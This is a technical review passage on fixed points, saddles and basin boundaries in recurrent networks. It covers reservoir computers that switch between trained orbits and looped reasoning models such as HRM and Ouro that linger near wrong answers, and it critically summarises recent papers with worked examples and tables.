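One way to choose λ is to match it to the saddle's unstable eigenvalue, λᵤ. Near the saddle, a solution ψ that depends only on the distance δ from the boundary is proportional to δ^(λ/λᵤ), so it crosses zero in a straight line when λ = λᵤ. When λ = 0.1λᵤ, ψ is so steep at the boundary that reducing δ by a factor of 1,000 only halves it, which is hard for a smooth neural network to reproduce. If the boundary has several saddles, there may be no single value of λ that suits them all.

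Dabholkar and Barak argue that their method can be more efficient than repeated simulation, because bisection runs through the same regions many times and slows down near the boundary. Training took about 5 minutes for the 64-unit network and up to 20 minutes for the ecological model, but they do not compare the two methods' running times. A simulation is simpler and more reliable for a single known push, while the learned function is useful for comparing many pushes or finding the best one.

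The 64-unit and 668-unit tests each involved one boundary between two attractors, so they do not show how well the method works in a large network with many boundaries. The method also assumes a constant input, so a text classifier would need a separate ψ for every word.

A smooth function can represent only a reasonably smooth boundary. In a ring of 80 oscillators, Yan and colleagues measured the fractal dimension of the boundaries within two-dimensional slices of state space. It rose from about 1, the value for an ordinary curve, to nearly 2 as they increased a phase shift in the coupling. At a dimension of 1.9, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would reduce the share of states with an uncertain outcome by only about 20%. The attractors in this system are not chaotic, so a network can settle into regular behaviour and still have a complicated boundary. The same difficulty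 arises in some reasoning models.

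## Reservoir computers that wander between states they failed to stabilise

A network can lose an attractor when a change in its weights makes the attractor touch the boundary of its basin. Trajectories that used to stay on the attractor can then leave across that boundary. Flynn and Amann (2024), in *Exploring the Origins of Switching Dynamics in a Multifunctional Reservoir Computer*, followed this process in a *reservoir computer*, a recurrent network with fixed random input and recurrent weights, where training adjusts only the readout.

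### Two orbits from one readout

The state r of their network obeys

dr/dt = γ[−r + tanh(Mr + σW_in u)]

where M holds the recurrent weights, W_in the input weights and u the input signal, while γ and σ set the speed of the network and the strength of the input. During training, u is a recorded signal. A linear regression that penalises large weights finds the readout that best reproduces u from the activities of the units and their squares. The network then runs with its own output in place of u. This closes the loop and gives a system without any external input, whose fixed points, saddles and attractors depend on the readout. The squares break the mirror symmetry seen in the flip-flop, which could otherwise produce unwanted mirror images of the trained attractors.

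To train one network on two attractors, Flynn and Amann drive it with the first signal, reset it, and drive it with the second. They discard the start of each run, when the state still depends on where it began, and fit a single readout to the combined data. If training succeeds, the starting state alone determines which attractor the network reproduces.

Their two signals come from a task that Flynn, Tsachouridis and Amann (2023) devised in *Seeing double with a multifunctional reservoir computer* to study overlapping attractors. Each signal traces a circle of radius 5. Orbit A is centred at (c, 0) and runs anticlockwise, and orbit B is centred at (−c, 0) and runs clockwise. When c = 5, the circles touch at the origin, where both orbits move straight down at the same speed. At that point, the network can distinguish them only by earlier inputs. How long past inputs affect the state depends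 on the *spectral radius* ρ, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of M.

### Losing one orbit, then the other

At ρ = 0.7 the network reproduced both orbits at every spacing. Flynn and Amann lowered ρ in steps of 0.001, refitting the readout and restarting the network from the previous position of each attractor.

| c | Circles | First orbit to lose stability | Second orbit to lose stability | Range of ρ with switching |
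|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 6 apart | none | none | none |
| 6.5 | 3 apart | A, at 0.277 | B, at 0.217 | 0.217 to 0.135 |
| 5.0 | touching | B, at 0.64 | A, at 0.631 | 0.631 to 0.37 |
| 3.5 | crossing | B, at 0.129 | A, at 0.124 | none |
| 2.0 | crossing | A, at 0.261 | B, at 0.23 | from 0.23, gone by 0.20 |

With c = 6.5, orbit A lost stability first. A network started on A followed a long chaotic transient and then settled on orbit B, the only attractor left. B became chaotic as ρ fell further. At ρ = 0.218, a trajectory left A, went around B and returned to the region of A before settling on B. At the next lower value of ρ, B had lost stability too, and the state moved back and forth between the two regions indefinitely, without any input. The pattern was irregular at ρ = 0.2, became periodic at a lower value and was irregular again by ρ = 0.155.

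Crossing circles can be easier for a reservoir computer to handle than touching ones. At c = 3.5 the orbits cross almost at right angles, so the direction of motion distinguishes them even where their positions coincide. Direction cannot be the whole explanation, because the switching returns at c = 2.0, where the directions differ even more, by about 133 degrees. Flynn and Amann attribute this to the larger overlap.

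They suggest that each orbit loses stability by colliding with a saddle. In the plane of the two outputs, trajectories approach a point near (0, −3) vertically and leave it horizontally, as they would at a saddle. This evidence is indirect because they infer the saddle from the shape of the trajectories. Minimising the speed function from states near that point would show whether a fixed point exists there and how many unstable directions it has.

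### How long the state stays

The transients on orbit A lengthened in steps as ρ approached the value at which A is stable. Each step added two laps, probably because A repeated itself only every two laps just before it lost stability. Between steps, the state sometimes nearly left A but stayed. At ρ = 0.2631 it nearly left after about 32 time units and again after 100, but did not leave until 191, or about 30 laps at the training speed.

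A list of this network's attractors would contain only orbit B, even though the network reproduces A for 30 laps when started on it. Each step of the search also ran for only 200 time units, so a transient lasting slightly longer than that would have looked like an attractor, and the reported threshold of 0.277 may be a little too low.

Flynn and Amann recorded 10,000 switches in each of two networks. They counted a switch only when the horizontal output had passed both −2 and 2, to exclude brief crossings of the middle.

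| | c = 6.5, ρ = 0.2 | c = 5.0, ρ = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Total time for 10,000 switches | about 300,000 | about 157,000 |
| Shortest and longest stay near A | 6.5 and 65 | 4.8 and 23.5 |
| Shortest and longest stay near B | 6.7 and 270 | 4.5 and 20.3 |

The longest stays were near the orbit that had lost stability last, B in the first network and A in the second.

The durations fell on several exponential branches, each for a particular number of full or partial laps before the state left. If the state were equally likely to leave at every moment, they would follow a single exponential curve. The second network had three branches for A and two for B. The branches were less distinct in the first network, except those for one or two laps and one for very long stays near B.

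The formula for the time spent near a saddle, T = (1/λ) ln(κ/δ), suggests why each branch might be exponential. If trajectories arrive spread evenly over small distances δ from the stable manifold, the fraction that stays longer than T is proportional to e^(−λT). Each branch should then decay at rate λ, which an analyst could compare with the saddle's unstable eigenvalue. Flynn and Amann do not report this comparison.

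### Why the remains form a new attractor

Flynn and Amann attribute the new attractor to the tanh function, which keeps every activity between −1 and 1. Because the state cannot escape to infinity, a new attractor must form if both orbits are unstable and no other attractor exists.

The results fit this explanation, which requires that there be no other attractor. At c = 3.5, a stable fixed point already existed when the second orbit lost stability, and the state went there instead of switching. At c = 6.5, the fixed point was stable only below ρ = 0.178, well after switching had begun. Bounded activity guarantees that something attracts the state, but it doesn't guarantee that the state visits the remains of both orbits. Visiting both requires trajectories that lead from each region to the other, and these already existed at ρ = 0.218.

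Flynn and Amann leave open whether the switching is closer to *chaotic itinerancy*, in which a trajectory wanders among the remains of former attractors, or to a *heteroclinic cycle* of connected saddles. The durations are evidence against an attracting heteroclinic cycle. On such a cycle, the state comes closer to the saddles with every round, so each stay lasts longer than the one before, until rounding errors or noise stop the growth. Here, stays of one or two laps remained common over 10,000 switches.

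A list of attractors for a switching network would usually have one entry, a chaotic set or a large cycle, and would not show that this attractor consists of two recognisable behaviours, how long each lasts or where the state passes between them. All the published results come from one random choice of M and W_in. Flynn and Amann say that other choices gave similar behaviour, with small differences in the thresholds and in which orbit lost stability first.

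### Attractors that nobody trained

In *Multifunctionality in a Reservoir Computer* (2020), Flynn, Tsachouridis and Amann trained a network of 1,000 units on two chaotic attractors, using a parameter to set each attractor's weight in the training data. They then ran the network from 1,000 random states. With equal weights, some trajectories ended at a stable fixed point between the two trained attractors. With weights of 45% and 55%, there was a second stable fixed point, closer to the attractor with the larger weight.

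The researchers tracked these untrained attractors by changing the weighting slightly, retraining the network and restarting it from its last position. When the network failed to reproduce one of the chaotic attractors, its state often settled on one of the same fixed points. These fixed points also existed when training succeeded, so the failure had not created them. At lower spectral radii, some gave way to cycles, and one cycle doubled its period repeatedly until it became a chaotic attractor that was in neither training set.

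Flynn and colleagues conclude that some untrained attractor will always be present. The later work with circles does not support this general claim, because at several values of ρ where the network reproduced both orbits, random starts found no untrained attractors. However, random starts cannot rule them out, because 1,000 starts have a 37% chance of missing an attractor whose basin fills 0.1% of the sampled region.

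Following attractors this way also cannot show the unstable fixed points between them. The researchers inferred that two stable branches ended because each had met an unstable branch in a saddle-node bifurcation. Minimising the speed function could locate the unstable branches directly.

### Attractors that fixed points do not lead to

Starting a network just off each saddle, as Sussillo and Barak did with the flip-flop, misses *hidden attractors*, whose basins do not touch any sufficiently small neighbourhood of a fixed point. Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026), in *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, studied one in a system called NE6:

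dx/dt = y, dy/dt = z, dz/dt = −y − xz − yz − 0.75

At a fixed point, y and z would both be zero, but then dz/dt would be −0.75. The system therefore has no fixed points, and its chaotic attractor is hidden.

A tanh reservoir like the one Flynn and Amann used cannot reproduce NE6's lack of fixed points, because with bounded feedback it must have at least one, as the flip-flop does. Zaman and colleagues instead used oscillators, whose states are phases that wrap around, so the network need not have a fixed point. Training can still create one, and many of their networks had fixed points even though they reproduced the attractor well. In one network, adding trajectories from outside the attractor to the training data moved the fixed point but did not remove it.

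The researchers tested three arrangements of oscillators at 420 combinations of coupling and input strength. They started the network slightly away from each fixed point they found, along that point's unstable directions, to see whether it reached the attractor. Only one network with every oscillator connected to every other passed this screening and also matched the statistics of NE6, compared with 14 networks with the oscillators in a ring. The researchers call these attractors only candidates because their search could have missed a fixed point or a path from one.

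They then changed the equation of one oscillator in the ring so that it keeps moving whenever all the others are still. This rules out fixed points whatever the readout, and the number of networks that met the criteria rose from 14 to 47. The increase does not by itself show better reconstruction, because the modified networks automatically pass the screening that ordinary ones can fail. Short-term prediction was slightly worse, with 83 failures compared with 75.

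### Switches that wait for a push

In Flynn and Amann's network the switching is a failure, but other networks have to switch to do their task. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2018) studies the two-bit flip-flop task in *echo state networks*, reservoir computers that update in discrete time steps. It describes the trained network as an *excitable network attractor*, a set of stable fixed points with connections along which a large enough push can move the state from one point to another. The threshold of a connection is the shortest distance from the fixed point where it starts to the basin of attraction of the one where it ends. A heteroclinic network instead connects saddles, which the state can leave without a push.

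A network of two units that they designed by hand shows how saddles set the thresholds:

x₁(t+1) = tanh(3x₁ + 0.6x₂)

x₂(t+1) = tanh(0.6x₁ + 3x₂)

The network has four attractors, four saddles and a repeller at the origin. Going from the memory (−1, 1) to (1, 1) takes a push of 0.49, but the reverse takes 1.39 because the saddle between them is much closer to (−1, 1). An unwanted flip of both bits, from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), takes only slightly more, 1.42. The network still performs the task because each pulse acts on only one unit. Ceni and colleagues therefore also define a threshold that counts only the directions in which inputs can move the state.

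Minimising the speed function located the fixed points of trained networks of 500 units. Each network was then run from a grid of states around each attractor. The attractors lay in a plane, but the switches between them took place in three dimensions.

One of these networks made a visible error around step 13,200 of a test. The search found two extra attractors. The state had moved from the memory (−1, −1) to one of them, where the output was (−0.84, −0.40). The mean squared error of about 10⁻³ would not have revealed the cause. Later pulses still had roughly the right effect because the extra attractors acted as substitutes for the nearby memories.

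The connections may also indicate how well a network tolerates noise. Of two networks with nearly the same training error, one had two unwanted connections and broke down at a noise level of 0.08, while the other had none and lasted until 0.14. This compares only two networks. The grid was also coarse, with 12 points along each edge of length 18, so it could easily have missed a narrow basin.

### Memories that turn into saddles

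A network can also follow a planned sequence without pushes if each memory becomes unstable at the right time. In *Memory Flows*, Betteti, Martin and colleagues (2026) designed a Hopfield network that does this. Each memory has a strength that changes much more slowly than the units' activity. While the network holds one memory, that memory's strength decays and its successor's strength grows, following a list of transitions that the designer supplies.

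For fixed strengths, each memory is a fixed point of the fast activity. Varying the strengths turns this point into a surface of fixed points, which Betteti and colleagues divide into an attracting and a saddle-type *memory manifold*. The state stays close to the attracting part until changes in the strengths carry it across the border into the saddle-type part. It then leaves along an unstable direction towards the next memory. The fixed point still exists when the state leaves, unlike at a ghost.

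In the worked example, each unit responds to an activity x with x/(1 + |x|). A memory of strength s exists while s is greater than 1. It is an attractor while its successor's strength is below s², and becomes a saddle of index 1 once that strength exceeds s². The gain controls how strongly the current memory builds up the next one, and the theory predicts that recall can sustain itself only above a gain of about 12.74. At a gain of 15, each memory should begin with a strength of about 6.8 and decay to 2.6, when its successor reaches 2.6², or about 6.8, and the cycle repeats.

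Simulations with uncorrelated memories agreed with the theory. Recall died out at a gain of 9 and continued at 15, and the switches came slightly later than predicted because the state takes time to leave the saddle. The agreement was weaker for random patterns, which overlap a little by chance, and small transitions continued even at a gain of 9. With strongly correlated memories, the network no longer followed the sequence.

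Each transition in the model also requires a small disturbance. If the memories are exactly uncorrelated and the state lies exactly on one of them, the state has no component along the next memory, so it stays on the saddle's stable manifold even after the saddle forms. According to the model's equations, the two unstable branches lead to the next memory and to its mirror image, with every sign reversed. With symmetric noise, the state would therefore follow each branch about half the time, unless a trace of earlier activity biased it towards one.

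## Reasoning models that settle on right and wrong answers

The networks in the last section move from one stored state to another. A network that solves puzzles may also pass through several states, but it has to stop at the right one. To reach it, some recent reasoning models apply the same block of layers repeatedly to a hidden state before they give an answer. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM) does this on Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and *looped language models* do it on text.

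Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, write HRM's update as

z(i+1) = F(z(i), x)

where x encodes the puzzle and z is the hidden state. They call each application of F a *segment*, and HRM runs up to 16 segments by default. Within a segment, one module updates four times and a slower one twice. Only the slower module's state carries over to the next segment, because the other module restarts from the same stored values each time.

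The puzzle does not change between segments, so the input is constant. The fixed points and boundaries of F therefore describe the dynamics throughout the run, whereas those of a text classifier at zero input describe only what happens after the last word.

The looped model trained in *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) adds a different learned vector at each iteration, so its map changes from loop to loop. Ouro, a looped language model with 1.4 billion parameters, receives the prompt only as its starting state, so all prompts of the same length share one map and differ only in where they start. In any looped language model, the input is constant only during the loops for one token, because each new token lengthens the text.

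### When a correct answer does not last

HRM's training method depends on fixed points. To save computation, HRM's designers calculate the gradient through one segment at a time. If the correct state z* is a fixed point, its derivative with respect to the weights θ is

∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

and they leave out the inverse. This is accurate only if the Jacobian J is small. For a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.95, the omitted factor is 20.

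Ren and Liu tested whether HRM keeps a correct answer once it has found one. It did so on puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, but only about 75% of the time on very simple puzzles missing only one row or one cell. It sometimes solved such a puzzle in the first two segments and then changed the answer, and sometimes never filled in a single missing cell correctly.

They attribute this to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles and so gave HRM little practice at keeping a nearly complete grid. Adding a simplified copy of each training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in, eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. Even if the answer stops changing, the state may not have reached a fixed point, because it can move without changing any digit.

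### Four kinds of trajectory

Ren and Liu plotted HRM's trajectories on their first two principal components and sorted them by eye into four kinds. In a trivial success, the state reaches the solution in the first few segments. In a non-trivial success, it stays near one point for many segments, then suddenly leaves in a perpendicular direction and reaches the solution almost at once. In a trivial failure, it wanders or oscillates without finding anything. In a non-trivial failure, it converges to a fixed point that gives a wrong answer.

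The error on a single hard puzzle typically falls quickly to a fairly low value, stays there for many segments and then drops to zero. Averaging over puzzles hides these plateaus. If the model solved a fifth of the remaining puzzles in each segment, the average error would fall smoothly by 20% per segment, even though the error on no single puzzle fell gradually.

For one non-trivial success, Ren and Liu started HRM from many points in the plane of the first two components. They describe a correct attractor and a misleading one, with a sharp line between their regions. Runs that started closer to the correct attractor solved the puzzle in one or two segments, while those that started closer to the misleading one stayed there for a large and varying number of segments or never left.

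Ren and Liu inferred this boundary from the runs alone, without computing a saddle or the eigenvalues at either point. The line is a basin boundary only where the slower states never reach the solution. Elsewhere, it separates states that reach the solution quickly from those that take longer.

The misleading point may not be an attractor. F is deterministic and the puzzle is constant, so a state inside an attractor's basin can never leave. Yet on this puzzle HRM's trajectory lingered near the misleading point and then left. The point could be a saddle with a weakly unstable direction, a ghost, or an attractor with a basin so small that the state stayed just outside it. Minimising the speed function from the plateau and computing the leading eigenvalues at the minimum would distinguish these cases.

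### A barrier between two grids

Ren and Liu suggest that misleading points resemble local minima of an error that HRM could compute without knowing the solution. Their measure, E, counts surplus digits in each row, column and box. Along the line from the misleading point to the correct one, E rose slightly and then fell to zero.

For example, swapping two digits in the same row and box of a solved grid creates such a barrier. Each of the two columns now contains one digit twice, so E = 2. Correcting the first cell repairs its column but puts the same digit twice in the row and in the box, while the second column is still wrong, so E = 3. Correcting the second cell then brings E to 0. A solver that changes one cell at a time and never accepts a higher E could not make this repair.

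Ren and Liu caution that it is too early to conclude that HRM minimises E. The long plateaus show at most that some wrong grids are hard to leave.

### Raising accuracy with many attempts

If HRM gets trapped near wrong answers, changing its starting conditions should help. Ren and Liu found no consistent benefit from adding noise to the hidden state, so they varied the puzzle and the weights instead. *Relabelling* swaps digits throughout a puzzle, for example turning every 1 into a 5, to make an equivalent puzzle that is a new input to HRM. They made nine such versions of each puzzle. *Model bootstrapping* uses ten sets of weights saved during the second half of training. Both methods take a majority vote among the runs that halt by themselves.

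| Method | Without simplified training puzzles | With simplified training puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Model bootstrapping | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelling | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Simplified puzzles raise the accuracy of a single run by only 4.9 percentage points, but they add 11.5 points when combined with both other methods. Combining all three methods presumably takes 100 runs per puzzle (ten sets of weights, each run on ten versions of the puzzle), so the increase from 55.0% to 96.9% does not compare methods that use equal compute. On Maze-Hard, a set of 30 × 30 mazes, bootstrapping and relabelling raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%. Misleading attractors were rarer there, and most failures came from unstable answers.

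*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) also describes its results as consistent with false fixed points in HRM. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), other researchers have used noise during inference to free both HRM and its simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from such points. One study reached 97% on Sudoku-Extreme by using the answer from the first member of an ensemble to halt. An early halt may be a sign of a correct answer because it means that the state did not linger near a wrong one.

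### Does HRM guess?

HRM makes no visible progress during a plateau, and it benefits from repeated attempts. Ren and Liu conclude from this that it is guessing rather than reasoning, but neither observation is strong evidence for that.

The error can plateau while the state keeps moving away from a saddle's stable manifold. Suppose the state starts 0.001 from the manifold and this distance grows by a factor of 1.6 per segment. It reaches 0.01 after 5 segments, 0.11 after 10 and 1.15 after 15. The answer may change only in the last few segments, even though the distance grows by the same factor in each one.

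Repeated attempts help any solver whose errors differ between attempts, including one that follows a definite procedure but breaks ties differently when the digits change. The results also rule out the simplest kind of guessing. If each of ten runs had an independent 55% chance of success and unsuccessful runs never halted, all ten would fail on only 0.03% of puzzles, but relabelling left 26.8% unsolved. Some of these failures may come from wrong answers that won the vote, but many puzzles are probably hard for HRM in every version.

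Other looped models clearly work step by step. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to multiply a sequence of permutations and give the running product at every position. Models trained with one loop per position solved one more position with each loop, and models trained with half as many loops solved two per loop. Sesodia and colleagues trained a 3.2-million-parameter model to follow a chain of up to 15 links. As the model looped, successive nodes of the chain became readable from its state. Replacing that state with one from another prompt showed that the answer depended on these intermediate results.

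These findings show that a network can repeat a block and still compute in an orderly way. They don't establish that HRM does so, because the tasks involved have known intermediate steps, while a Sudoku can be solved in many orders. The evidence on HRM supports the claim that its success depends heavily on where the state starts and that it often spends many segments near wrong answers. This is a narrower claim than saying that HRM guesses.

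### Mapping the time to an answer

HRM has a fixed starting state, but many looped models start from an arbitrary one. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how the starting state affects the time to an answer. For each puzzle, they picked two random perpendicular directions in state space and started the model from each point of a 200 × 200 grid on the plane through them. They counted the loops until the decoded answer stopped changing.

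Their main tests covered four models and tasks:

- Equilibrium Reasoners (EqR), trained to have attractors at the solutions, on Sudoku-Extreme
- Fixed-Point Reasoning Models (FPRM), which halt when the state nearly stops moving, on mazes
- Parcae, a looped language model with 140 million parameters, on Countdown arithmetic puzzles
- TRM on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles

The settling time varied smoothly across the plane on easy problems, but on hard ones, regions with different settling times formed intricate patterns that contained smaller versions of themselves.

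Nearly all the starting states lead to the same answer, so the regions that Lai and colleagues call basins are not separate basins of attraction. The researchers excluded maps in which fewer than 90% of starting states reached the model's final answer or more than 1% ran out of loops. The remaining maps show delays and leave out puzzles on which a wrong attractor captures many states.

To measure the complexity of a map, they divided it into boxes and calculated the entropy −Σ p ln p of the settling times in each, where p is the share of runs with a given time. The average over the boxes is the *basin entropy*. It correlated strongly with the average number of loops in all four models, each tested on at least 300 maps. This is weak evidence for fractals, because longer runs allow more variety in settling times. If the settling time rises smoothly from 10 to 17 loops across a box, with equal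 shares of all eight values, the entropy is ln 8, or about 2.1.

Better evidence comes from magnifying the maps and measuring the fraction of starting states whose settling time changes when they are shifted by a small distance ε. If that fraction is proportional to ε^α, the boundaries in the plane have dimension 2 − α. Some models' maps stayed about as complex under magnification. Others produced *slim fractals*, whose dimension falls as the resolution increases until the boundaries become ordinary curves.

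Lai and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that even an infinitesimal change in the starting state can lengthen a run by orders of magnitude. The claim also cannot hold for EqR, because they limited it to 24 loops, and a limited number of steps of a smooth map generally cannot create detail at every scale. The maps do show strong sensitivity at the scales tested.

### Delayed by a saddle but not trapped

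Lai and colleagues explain the patterns by *transient chaos*, in which nearby trajectories separate as they would in a chaotic system but eventually settle. They compare the state to a ball falling through a Plinko board in which the pegs are saddles and all the balls end in the same place.

In the flip-flop, the two unstable branches of a saddle lead to different memories. If both branches lead to the solution instead, the saddle affects the route and the delay but not the answer. Neighbouring states may take different times to leave the saddle. If only one branch passes a second saddle, their arrival times can also differ by the full delay there.

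As in the ReLU networks, a series of saddles produces chaos only if the state can return to regions it has left. A model that reduced some error at every loop could not return, so it would have no transient chaos. If these models do have transient chaos, as Lai and colleagues claim, they cannot be strictly minimising an error such as E.

To find where routes divide, Lai and colleagues use a version of the *fast Lyapunov indicator*, which astronomers developed to study asteroid orbits. At every loop, they compare each run's decoded answer with those of its nearest neighbours on the grid. The indicator is the largest difference during the run. A high value means that two runs with nearly the same start gave very different intermediate answers before they agreed again.

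Across puzzles, this indicator correlated strongly with how often the decoded answer changed. But the two measures are not independent, because two runs that follow the same route one loop apart differ whenever the answer changes, even without a saddle between them. Comparing each state with the nearest point on the neighbouring trajectory, regardless of when that point occurs, would remove this effect.

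Decoding the states gives more direct evidence of what the slow regions contain. Fast runs went straight to the solution, while slow ones stayed near answers that were almost right, which were grids with repeated digits in Sudoku and dead ends in mazes. This agrees with Ren and Liu's plateaus, but ghosts would produce the same behaviour. The sensitivity to the starting state favours saddles, because a ghost delays all trajectories that pass through its whole channel by about the same amount.

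### Unstable directions in small models

Lai and colleagues counted unstable eigenvalues only in a small looped transformer. They trained it to solve eight linear equations in eight unknowns, using arithmetic modulo 3. Each unknown can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible answers.

Early in training, the model had many attractors, most of them wrong answers, and its settling times showed no fractal pattern. After about 150,000 training steps, accuracy and basin entropy rose abruptly, and unstable eigenvalues appeared along the trajectories. Lai and colleagues conclude that the wrong attractors became saddles, which slow the state but no longer hold it. Only the unknowns that require several steps of elimination had directions in which small changes grew, unlike those the model could find by direct substitution.

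This is good evidence that learning to solve the equations introduced instability. But Lai and colleagues do not report locating the saddles, and an unstable eigenvalue at a moving state does not prove that a fixed point is nearby. They also did not count eigenvalues in the Sudoku, maze or ARC models.

In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) located saddles exactly in networks whose states have only 16 to 20 coordinates. These networks classify a number h as positive or negative and must sometimes retain the answer after h is removed. Kim solved for the fixed points and followed them as h increased. Ten networks trained from different random weights all reached perfect accuracy. In five, the attractor for the wrong answer merged with a saddle and vanished. In another, it became unstable while the state circled around it. One network kept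 both attractors over the whole range of h, and three had only one attractor.

The pair leaves a ghost where it vanishes, and the delay follows the formula π/(2√r), as in the work of Dinc and colleagues. In this formula, r = gbε, where ε is the distance of h from the value at which the pair vanishes. The constants g and b are calculated from derivatives of the network at the merger, so the formula has no fitted parameters. In seven networks, the measured delays averaged 1.006 times the prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.026.

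This law also predicts how many problems remain unsolved. A delay lasts longer than N loops only if ε is below a value proportional to 1/N², so if the problems are spread evenly over ε, the unsolved fraction falls as 1/N². A problem still unsolved after N loops then takes 2N loops in total on average. Near a saddle, by contrast, if the starting states are spread evenly around the stable manifold, the unsolved fraction falls exponentially and the expected remaining time stays constant. Kim varied the problem and Lai and colleagues varied the starting state, so one could look for both patterns in a Sudoku model.

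### Cycles inside a language model's loop

Looped language models repeat a stack of several layers. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of them for 128 loops on 256 mathematical word problems. The states quickly approached a fixed point in Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama, but kept drifting in Ouro.

At such a fixed point, each layer has its own constant state. Suppose a loop has two layers that compute 0.5x + 1 and 0.5x − 1. The loop has a fixed point at x = −2/3, which the first layer maps to 2/3 and the second maps back to −2/3. Recording the state after every layer therefore shows a cycle, but the state recorded once per loop stays constant, whereas in a limit cycle it would change from one loop to the next. The stability test gives the same result whichever layer the loop starts from, because the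 loop's Jacobians at the corresponding points have the same eigenvalues.

Blayney and colleagues relate convergence to *input injection*, in which the model receives the prompt again at every loop. In 12-layer models with random weights, none of the designs without injection was stable, while most designs with it had stable fixed points. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers was unstable even with injection.

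They explain part of this by writing the update as Ax + Be + R(x), where x is the state, e is the prompt and R contains the nonlinear layers. Without injection, A is the identity and does not shrink the state. In trained versions of Llama, TinyLlama and OLMo-2 with injection, the largest eigenvalue of A had a magnitude between 0.45 and 0.52. But A is only part of the Jacobian. For example, if A = 0.5 and R adds 0.8x, deviations grow by 30% per loop. In all of Kim's networks, the largest eigenvalue of A was 0.90, yet eigenvalues of the full Jacobian still reached 1.

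A controlled experiment provides evidence that A matters in practice. Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number in a modified 140-million-parameter Parcae and trained the model with up to 16 loops. With A = 0.25, it remained stable when run for up to 128 loops. With A = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops.

### Training for stability

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces STARS, a training method intended to make Ouro more stable. STARS varies the number of loops and penalises large eigenvalues of the Jacobian. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

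| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ouro with ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Ouro with STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

STARS made the model more accurate at every number of loops tested, but its accuracy still fell by 8.6 percentage points between four loops and eight. In a much smaller model trained on four-digit addition, STARS kept accuracy at 100% for every number of loops tested.

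Yang and colleagues considered finding the fixed point or computing all the eigenvalues during training to be too much computation, so they penalise the Jacobian, J, at the current state. They multiply a random vector by J once, rescale the result to length 1 and measure how much J stretches the rescaled vector.

This estimate can miss a saddle. Suppose J has 1,000 eigenvalues with perpendicular eigenvectors, one equal to 1.5 and the others to 0.5. A random vector has only a small component along the unstable direction, so the estimate is typically about 0.52 instead of 1.5. Averaging over many examples reduces noise but does not correct this error. The better accuracy shows that the penalty is useful, but not that the states are stable in every direction.

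### Oscillation before and after the answer

In some looped models, the state oscillates from one loop to the next. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, asked whether this motion is part of the computation or only delays its end. Near correct solutions, FPRM's state alternates between two sides of a fixed point, and HRM's state spirals inwards.

They split a small deviation from the fixed point into an oscillating part u and a remainder e, which approximately obey

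u(t+1) = Su(t)

e(t+1) = Ae(t) + Bu(t)

Here A is a different matrix from the one in the previous model, and u comes from projecting onto left eigenvectors, as the selection vector does in the decision network. The oscillation drives the remainder through B, so a slowly decaying oscillation also slows the decay of everything coupled to it. A remainder that would halve with each loop on its own would need 10 loops to shrink by a factor of 1,000. When coupled to an oscillation that shrinks by 5% per loop, it needs about 135.

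Park and Rusch tested this by halving or removing u once, close to the solution, and then running the unmodified network. In both FPRM and HRM, the remainder responded as the equations predicted. In FPRM, removing the slow mode reduced the settling time from 218 to 162 layer applications without changing the answer. But suppressing the alternation before the answer had stabilised lowered accuracy. The same kind of motion can therefore help the network find an answer and then delay settling.

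They also built a model, QRR, in which the state of each token can rotate without affecting the answer. Such a state may never stop moving, so a search for fixed points must ignore the rotation or it will find none. QRR solved 97.9% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with 7 million parameters. It halted after a median of 27 loops, compared with 122 for FPRM. When it halted, its answer was wrong 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% for FPRM. The higher rate suggests that FPRM too settles at wrong fixed points, or at points where its state moves slowly enough to pass its halting test.

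A correct final state may not attract in every direction. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports that the state's motion drops sharply once the computation is complete, but the Jacobian still has strongly expanding directions. These directions do not necessarily make the state a saddle. For example, a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) roughly doubles the length of the push (0, 1) in one step, but the push eventually shrinks to zero because both eigenvalues are 0.5. Showing that the state is unstable would require an eigenvalue outside the unit circle at a true fixed point.

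### Why saddles are hard to find at this scale

| Model | Size | What researchers computed |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's decision networks | 16–20 state coordinates | Attractors, saddles and their eigenvalues |
| TRM | 7 million parameters | Settling times from many starting states |
| EqR | 7 million | Settling times and correct fixed points |
| FPRM | 7 million | Settling times, correct fixed points and their slowest mode |
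| HRM | 27 million | Runs from many starting states, correct fixed points and their slowest mode |
| Parcae | 140 and 770 million | Settling times and convergence |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | Convergence and a rough estimate of stretching |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | Convergence |

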